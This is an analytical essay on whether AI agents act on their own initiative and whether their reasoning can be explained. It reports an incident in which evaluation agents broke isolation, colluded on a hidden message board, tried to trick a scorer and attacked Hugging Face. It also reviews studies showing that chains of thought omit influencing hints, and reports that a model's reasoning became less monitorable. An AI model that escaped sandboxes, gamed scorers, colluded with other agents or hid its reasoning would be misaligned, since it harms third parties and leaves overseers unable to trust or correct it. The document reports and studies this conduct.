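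These are results about ability. They have no bearing on initiation, since every video and every game began with somebody's instruction. A better candidate is a system that carries on after its pictures stop. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, describe a network that predicts how an environment will change. An encoder converts each observation into a vector e, another component converts the chosen action into a vector u, and a looped block L combines them with the previous state h:

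hₖ = L(hₖ₋₁, eₖ, uₖ)

To train a separate network that chooses actions, the system can leave out the observation and continue from its own predictions:

hₖ₊₁ = L(hₖ, 0, uₖ)

It can run like this for many steps, choosing actions and predicting their results without outside input. Researchers often call these sequences "imagined". Each one still starts from a state that earlier observations helped produce, and the training program sets when it starts. Small errors also build up, so without new observations the predictions drift away from the real environment.

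### Where an agent's later inputs come from

A language model in a scaffold can do something similar with text. As a run gets longer, more of what the model reads is material that the system itself produced:

| What enters the context | Where it came from | Is it current input? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's request | Outside | Yes |
| A web page | Outside, though the model chose which page to fetch | Yes |
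| A calculator's answer | A tool inside the system | No |
| A note from an hour ago | The model | No |
| A timed call | A clock in the software | No, but it is an identifiable trigger |

After an agent has run for several hours, the original request may be a few lines in a context of many thousands. The composition argument still holds, but the request alone explains less and less of what the agent does next. Researchers have measured how much the material the system itself produces affects its behavior.

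### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra two scores on the same set of games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the same day in September 2026.

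The two scores come from different harnesses, which is another word for scaffolds. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it gets too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much reasoning Astra does:

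| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this 34-point gap. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had published between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which Sol had scored on the standard harness.

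OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness of the time and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results with Astra show a similar effect.

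Neither test reports a separate score for each feature, so it is hard to tell which helps more. In the bottom row of the table, reasoning was off and there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score by more than 60 points. So perhaps Astra gained mostly from having a better record of what it had already seen and done.

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game, so the adapter's advantage doesn't come from extra hints. The weights were also the same. The scores differ because one harness returns much more of the system's own history to the model. It is true that the output is a function of the input, but this is a poor summary of what happened because the harness determines how much of that history the input includes. What Astra can do therefore depends on which harness it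 runs in.

Some of this returning material is quite original. Astra made up a shorthand for the games as it played, writing one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Nobody gave Astra this notation or asked for these particular programs, but its later moves depended on them.

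On the initiation reading, however, Astra isn't free of its prompt. The harness sends Astra the state of the game and waits for an action, so each move has an obvious trigger. Astra works out its own goals within the game, much as Voyager does in Minecraft, but it doesn't decide to start playing.

### Eighteen agents with nothing to do

An experiment on whether models act on their own initiative should give them no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came close to this with six models from 2025. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. Each agent could save and search notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly and did not write first. It could not browse the web or run code. At the end of each cycle, the software called the model again with its full history and a private note it had written to itself.

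The instructions at the start of each cycle included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." None of the agents sat idle. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
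| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent began by reviewing from memory how ants find food. It then came up with a "negative pheromone" that marks routes to avoid, and turned it into an algorithm with equations for when it would be stable. In the eighth and ninth cycles it planned an experiment and wrote a program for it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning alone and found four faults.

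A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own actions. It predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it started by reading its notes instead. It recorded the failure and moved on to predicting broader kinds of action. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It then turned to theories of consciousness and ended with the idea that a finite conversation has more meaning than an endless one.

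None of the agents asked for more capabilities, complained about the limits of its tools or tried to continue after its session ended.

Szeider then had every model read each of the 18 histories as its own and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok always gave themselves 1 when they read their own histories, while Gemini and Sonnet averaged 8.3 with theirs. But when Grok read Sonnet's histories as its own, it gave itself an average of 9.3. The ratings depend on the text in the context, so they are poor evidence about what any of these models experiences. Szeider does not claim that the models are conscious, and attributes all three patterns mainly to training on human writing.

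### What the experiment still supplied

The agents had no task, but the prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. An agent that follows those instructions will explore something. The software's template also had the model reflect and plan between cycles, which may be why every agent did so. To find out how much the wording matters, someone would have to repeat the runs with instructions that mention rest or silence as often as exploration.

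The operator contributed more than the word "brief" suggests. When the Gemini agent asked what it was for, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first subject. The Opus agent's closing thought about finite conversations came after the operator remarked, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". Sonnet's agents sent on average 8.3 messages per run and o3's only 0.7, so o3's projects are better evidence of what a model does by itself.

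The consistency within each model is partly to be expected, because Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2. With so little randomness in the choice of tokens, three runs with the same instructions should start out much alike. Grok, however, produced one run of each kind even at temperature zero, perhaps because of small rounding differences or different replies from the operator.

The software's next call triggered each cycle, so the agents did not start themselves. But the call contained nothing about ants. That subject came from the model's weights, the random draws and the notes from earlier cycles, so an observer who knew only the trigger could not have predicted what the agents would do.

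### Moltbook and the heartbeat

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026. Within days it had over 120,000 posts, including some in which agents discussed forming a union or founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* explains that a person has to register each agent and direct it to post on particular subjects, although from outside the agents looked like a society that had started by itself. The agents' software also has a "heartbeat" function that calls them at regular intervals and encourages them to take part. Without these calls, an agent would post nothing between its owner's requests.

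Like an alarm clock that gets a person up to write, the heartbeat explains when an agent posts but not what it writes. On Moltbook, that depends partly on the owner's instructions and partly on other agents' posts, which are current input to the agent but were produced within the site. A religion could therefore take shape there without any owner having asked for one, or an owner could have suggested it as a joke. Distinguishing these cases would require the agents' full logs, including their owners' instructions. People may also have written some of the posts themselves.

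### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and exchange messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

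OpenAI let in outside investigators, who published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

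The investigators searched the agents' chains of thought for their aims. The most common stated reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were seeking solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use. Deceiving people rarely seemed to be a motive. None of this suggests that the agents had a purpose unconnected with their assignment. Most were trying to get a passing score and no longer restricted how they got it.

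The task explains part of this. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board during it. The setup also contributed, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and given the agents a large reasoning budget. An agent that has a large budget, an impossible problem and no acceptable way to give up will eventually try things that nobody intended.

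Training explains another part. CyberScoop reports that the internal model behind most of the attack had undergone training meant to make agents more persistent and better at working together. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding system had become more common, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased, a habit OpenAI believes grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

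The agents also influenced one another. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a third agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective". As on Moltbook, each message was external input to the agent that read it, even though it came from within the group.

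A mistaken belief kept the attack going. Most of the agents had already obtained the code they needed by cheating, but they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had found it properly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Someone who knew only the assigned task and the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to stop days earlier. Their persistence makes sense only given what they were trying to achieve and what they wrongly believed. List and Martela count this kind of explanation in favour of calling a system an agent.

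### Unrequested, but not untriggered

Carchidi can reply that every step of the attack goes back to the moment OpenAI started the evaluation. That is true, and on the initiation reading it settles the matter, but it isn't reassuring. An action can have a clear trigger without anyone having asked for, expected or wanted it, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

There is some evidence that different training would have prevented the attack. OpenAI built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a very hard or impossible problem and could go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But the two models differ in more than their safety training, and a company's test based on one known incident is weak evidence about situations the company has not thought of.

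The outside investigation has limits too. Greenblatt says that nearly all of its data came from 7 to 13 July and that confirming OpenAI's report was outside its scope. OpenAI's training-based explanation therefore rests on OpenAI's word. Mother Jones reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to search the records. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

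According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Researchers could test both by retraining a model without the rewards for cheating, or by giving the same agents solvable problems or a way to give up without penalty, and then counting how many still leave their assigned environment. If the behaviour persisted through all of these changes, the task and the training would start to look like a poor explanation for it.

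### If the weights kept changing

All the systems described so far had fixed weights while they worked. They could save notes, but deleting the notes would bring back the original model. A system that learns during use would change more deeply, and some researchers see this as the missing step towards independence.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built an early version of a model that helps to train itself in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes study notes on it, such as facts that follow from the text. Software then trains the model on those notes and tests it on the passage without showing it the text again. The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47 per cent after it had learned by reinforcement to write more useful notes. After many updates in a row, though, it began to forget earlier passages.

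The model here helps produce its own later weights, which is a bigger step than writing its own later context. Its "built-in capabilities" are no longer fixed, because they depend on what it has already read and written. But the researchers chose the passages, and a program set the training times. The composition argument would still apply even if the system chose both itself.

Continuous learning would make it much harder to trace an action to its trigger. When an agent's weights are fixed, everything that prompted it is in its context or saved files, where people can read it. An agent that learns continuously might make a remark in October because of a web page it read in March, when the only remaining trace of that page is a tiny change spread over billions of weights. This is much closer to a person's situation, since nobody can say which of a lifetime's experiences led someone to mention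 a camping trip in front of a painting.

Such a system might well pass the initiation test in practice, because no observer could identify the trigger. Its developers could still show that it fails if they had kept every version of the weights and a record of every input. They could restore the March version, replay the later inputs without that one page, and see whether the October remark disappeared.

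## Can researchers explain and predict what a reasoning model does?

By restoring old weights and replaying the inputs, developers could show that a page a model read in March caused its remark in October. But a replay is just another run of the system, and the explanation reading asks whether there is a shorter account. Three different claims about an output are easy to confuse here:

| Claim | What it takes | For 17 × 6 − 25 |
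|---|---|---|
| The output is explicable in principle | A complete record of the weights, context, draws and machine state, from which someone could trace every step | True, as for any language model |
| Somebody has explained it | A short account of how the model got there that has survived an experiment | True only if someone has looked inside that model |
| It is predictable | A way to give the output, or some feature of it, without running the model | True, since anyone with a calculator gets 77 |

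People can predict a model's answer without being able to explain how the model reached it. Even when they work out how it reached one answer, they may not be able to predict what it will do next.

Reasoning models seem to make explanation easy, because they write out their working. Whether that text explains the answer is something researchers can test.

### Slipping the model an answer

One test is to influence a model's answer and see whether its chain of thought mentions the influence. Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. If a model answers A without a hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint very probably changed the answer, so a faithful chain should mention it. Among the answers that changed in this way, Claude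 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation. Others disclosed the supposed answer in a data tag, described what an automatic grader expected, or claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. He had two methods of judging whether a chain acknowledged the hint, and they gave quite different rates:

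| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5 ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. The keyword method accepted any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the chain relied on it. A chain can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason, and for that hint the rate was 97 per cent by the keyword method and 54 per cent by Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice what Anthropic found. Young attributes this to his more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

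Some models that seemed to leave out a hint may have changed their answers for unrelated reasons. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model's answer can vary between runs even at temperature zero. In a sixth condition, he added no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list. Models switched to it in about 3 per cent of those runs. They switched in 11 per cent of runs with the hint about an earlier conversation, so perhaps a quarter of those switches had nothing to do with the hint. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate for that hint from 36 per cent to about half, which is still low.

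The kind of hint matters more than the size of the model. Models mentioned the stolen answer key in their chains 79 per cent of the time, and the number of weights active per token barely predicted how often they mentioned hints. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate is therefore a poor summary of a model, but in every version of the experiment, some influences were missing from the chain.

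Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in 93 per cent of the reasoning chains from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but in none of its final answers.

### Mazes with the wrong working

A chain of thought could leave out something that influenced the answer and still contain the steps that led to it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Pages of ordinary prose are hard to check against that description. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on mazes, where a program can check every step.

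The training text included the working of A*, a standard search method. A* gives each cell of the maze a score

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest score next. If the goal is at (2, 5) and the search has taken one step to reach (1, 4), then g is 1, h is 1 + 1 = 2, and f is 3. The record of a search lists each cell with its g and h, and the network learned to write such a record before giving a path.

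Some networks trained on the correct record for each maze. For others, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the working for a different one but still had the right path. On mazes without loops, the results were:

| Training data | Mazes solved | Solutions with valid working | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid working after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
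| Path only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct working | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Another maze's working | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |

The network trained on irrelevant working did slightly better than the one trained on correct working, and far better than the one that wrote none. On cave-like mazes it scored 89 per cent, against 56 per cent for the network trained on correct working. Reinforcement learning raised the latter's score on these mazes to 89 per cent, while the share of its working that was valid fell from 81 to 43 per cent. Networks trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled records did worse than those trained on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the consistency of the working matters more than its meaning.

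This is strong evidence that intermediate text can improve an answer without being a valid derivation of it, but weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning models. The networks with irrelevant working wrote nonsense because their training data contained nothing else, whereas R1 learned from text in which the steps usually do lead to the conclusion. The standard for validity was also strict, since one wrong step among thousands of tokens made the whole record invalid, so the correctly trained network's 97.7 per cent is impressive. Its working got worse on harder mazes, though. When the correct record was 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, longer than any in a separate training run, the network solved 16 per cent of the mazes, and only about half of those solutions had valid working.

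In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking", and should judge answers by checking the answers themselves. They point out that a person exclaims "aha" when something has just changed in their mind, while a model that writes "aha" has one more token in its context for the next pass. They also cite their own experiment, in which people who saw a model's working trusted its answers more, whether or not the answers were correct.

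The warning about trust is well founded whatever happens inside the model. The argument about "aha" is less convincing, because one more token can change everything a model does next, as when 112 replaces 102. Kim and colleagues doubled the number of puzzles their model solved by strengthening a feature for surprise. That experiment counters the complaint by Kambhampati and colleagues that Kim's "society of thought" account never connects the narrative in the chain to the result.

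Kambhampati and colleagues deny that a reader can rely on the tokens. They don't claim that the tokens are useless, or that nobody should study how they help the model. The theory of written steps is compatible with their view. A model that tracks a thousand swaps of five objects in writing has to store something like the current arrangement in its tokens, but no theorem requires it to use a notation that people can read.

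### Doing work without giving a full report

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiments don't distinguish an unfaithful chain of thought from an incomplete one. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced billions of calculations. The professor's opinion may still have changed the answer through a chain that never mentions the professor.

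To test this, they separated the hint from the chain it produces. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it reads question x and chain c. Write xₕ for the question with the hint and cₕ for the chain the model writes after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer starts at 10 per cent (the figures are invented). Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 40 per cent, a direct effect of 30 points. Removing the hint but keeping the new chain gives 45 per cent, an indirect effect of 35 points. In the actual tests, the professor hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the hint.

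When a data tag revealed the answer, the hint's direct effect was usually larger than its indirect effect through the chain of thought, as if the model had chosen the answer first and then written a justification. When a pattern of black squares marked the right answers in worked examples, more of the hint's influence passed through the chain. For the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the data tag's indirect effect was negative, meaning that the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

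Zaman and Srivastava also replaced each chain of thought that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 72 per cent in one. The language model used to identify chains that omitted the hint was inaccurate, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so they repeated the test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same result.

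The reasoning chain affects the answer, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. For example, a professor's preference for C might lead a model to write a chain that argues for C without mentioning the professor. Those arguments would move the model towards C, but a reader would still be wrong about why it changed its answer, because the chain leaves out the one fact the reader needs.

A result from Zaman and Srivastava has the same weakness. They adapted pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 chains. They take this as evidence that the model could have mentioned the hint all along. That may be right, but someone who reads only one chain doesn't see what the other 15 mention.

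### Which sentences change the answer

Researchers can also test how much a single sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this by cutting the chain just before the sentence, letting the model continue many times from there, and comparing the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays. If the model answers "77" in 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence, but in only 50 of 100 with a different sentence in its place, the original sentence has a large effect on the answer.

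In two models distilled from R1, sentences that organised the work, such as those setting out a plan or going back to check something, tended to matter more than those that carried out calculations. A model can recover more easily from losing a calculation than from a change of plan. If the sentence "17 × 6 is 102" is removed, the model can do the multiplication a sentence later and still reach 77. Resampling therefore shows which sentences the model could not easily have done without, but it can miss others that the answer depended on, including calculations.

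Another method trains the model to make a given step unlikely, which removes the step from the weights rather than from the text. Zaman and Srivastava applied this method to chains that omitted the hint. At least half of the chains from a small Llama model contained a step whose removal changed the model's answer. They could use the method only where the model gave the same answer with and without its chain.

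### Inside one addition

If the text is an unreliable guide, researchers can look at the activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They built a substitute for parts of the network from features that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular token, and checked the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

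In one example, a model adds 36 and 59 using two processes that run in parallel. One estimates the total from the rough size of the numbers and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" indicates a total that ends in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The model also uses the last-digit feature in text that contains no sum, such as when it works out the year of a journal from its volume number.

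When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is consistent with Sarkar's (2024) argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that asking for an explanation just starts another run of the model, which produces text that looks like an explanation. He mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes.

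Sarkar is right that such text has no special authority, but his argument doesn't show that a model can never report on its own processing, because the attention layers can draw on stored results from earlier passes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

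Circuit tracing gives a good short account of how a model adds 36 + 59, but it doesn't always work. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic estimated at the time that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens involves 10,000 passes, so nobody could trace all of it by hand.

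### Reading the steps inside a loop

Looped models do some of their reasoning without writing it down, so methods that examine a model's internals matter more. The best results so far come from the tiny networks that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow arrows around a circle of points. Besides using probes, they applied a logit lens after each turn of the loop to see what the network would have answered at that stage. In one network, after the fourth turn the lens gave the point reached in four steps, with a probability of 53 per cent, and after the seventh it gave the point reached in seven steps, with a probability of nearly 100 per cent.

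This method followed the whole walk in only one trained network for each number of turns. Another network, which ran 16 turns, reached the right answer by the tenth turn, but the probes never found the second to seventh points of the walk. It may have stored them in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or used another method that skips them. So two networks with the same design, training procedure and answers can differ in how well researchers can explain them.

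Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate values at rows of dots in larger models, but they knew in advance which values to look for. Researchers would not have that knowledge for the steps of a new mathematical proof.

### Predicting answers from outside

An observer can sometimes forecast a model's behaviour without any of these methods. Holtzman and colleagues judge a predictor by how little uncertainty it leaves about the output, measured in bits. If a model is equally likely to choose any of four options, an observer faces 2 bits of uncertainty. A rule that narrows the choice to two equally likely options leaves 1 bit, so it removes half the uncertainty. The result depends on which inputs people test, because a rule that works for ordinary questions may fail completely on gibberish.

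One such rule, from the hint experiments, is that models often switch to the hinted answer. When Young told models that an option came from a stolen answer key, they switched to that option in 54 per cent of runs, although it was always wrong. Someone who knew only about the hint could have predicted many of these answers without reading the reasoning.

The models' own explanations are less helpful for prediction. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an earlier study led by Yanda Chen, tested expectations of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that they were often wrong. How plausible an explanation sounded was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's other answers.

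Predicting whether a model will succeed is easier than predicting what it will write. Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), rated questions on 18 scales for the knowledge and kinds of reasoning they require. A simple predictor used the ratings to forecast whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a new question correctly, and was right about 88 per cent of the time. Always guessing "correct" would also score well for a model that rarely fails, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Still, the predictor uses only 18 numbers per question rather than the model's billions of weights.

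These forecasts count against the claim that such models are inexplicable in general, but they don't predict what a long answer will contain. For example, nobody could have used 18 ratings to write down Astra's disproof of a conjecture open since 1931.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

Developers also want to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. This differs from Bedau's weak emergence, which concerns whether a system's behaviour can be derived only by simulation.

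Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Its score is then p¹⁰:

| Correct per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
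| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a large collection of tasks, researchers found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. With smoother measures, many of the jumps disappeared.

That doesn't settle the matter, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run. Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth measures. Performance on the programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues used jumped similarly during reinforcement learning.

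The dispute has therefore narrowed. Developers can forecast some averages very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final error on text using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success on a set of programming problems using runs with at most a thousandth. It is much harder to predict which tasks a new model will master, and when. But as the table shows, an unexpected jump in ability may still have a simple explanation afterwards, so this unpredictability is not evidence that a model goes beyond its mechanism.

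### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessors. Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from it the important things about what the model is doing, such as whether it is cheating on a test. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning chains remain highly informative for monitoring despite their omissions. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since investigators learned a great deal from agents that wrote openly about tricking the scorer.

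A chain could become less informative if a model did more of the work within each pass and less in the text. The model might also write in a compressed notation, like the shorthand Astra made up for the ARC games, or leave out the considerations a monitor is looking for. Rewarding only correct answers could encourage any of these changes because it doesn't reward working that people can follow, and in the cave-like mazes this kind of training made the working worse even as the answers improved.

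Astra's output is still as determined as that of earlier models, but a person can learn less from reading the text. Explanation, unlike determination, depends on what researchers know and on whether the model works in a form they can follow, so a new version can be harder to explain than the last. Researchers could compensate by tracing more of the computation inside the network, but people outside OpenAI don't have Astra's weights and have to rely on its answers and whatever reasoning the company lets them see.
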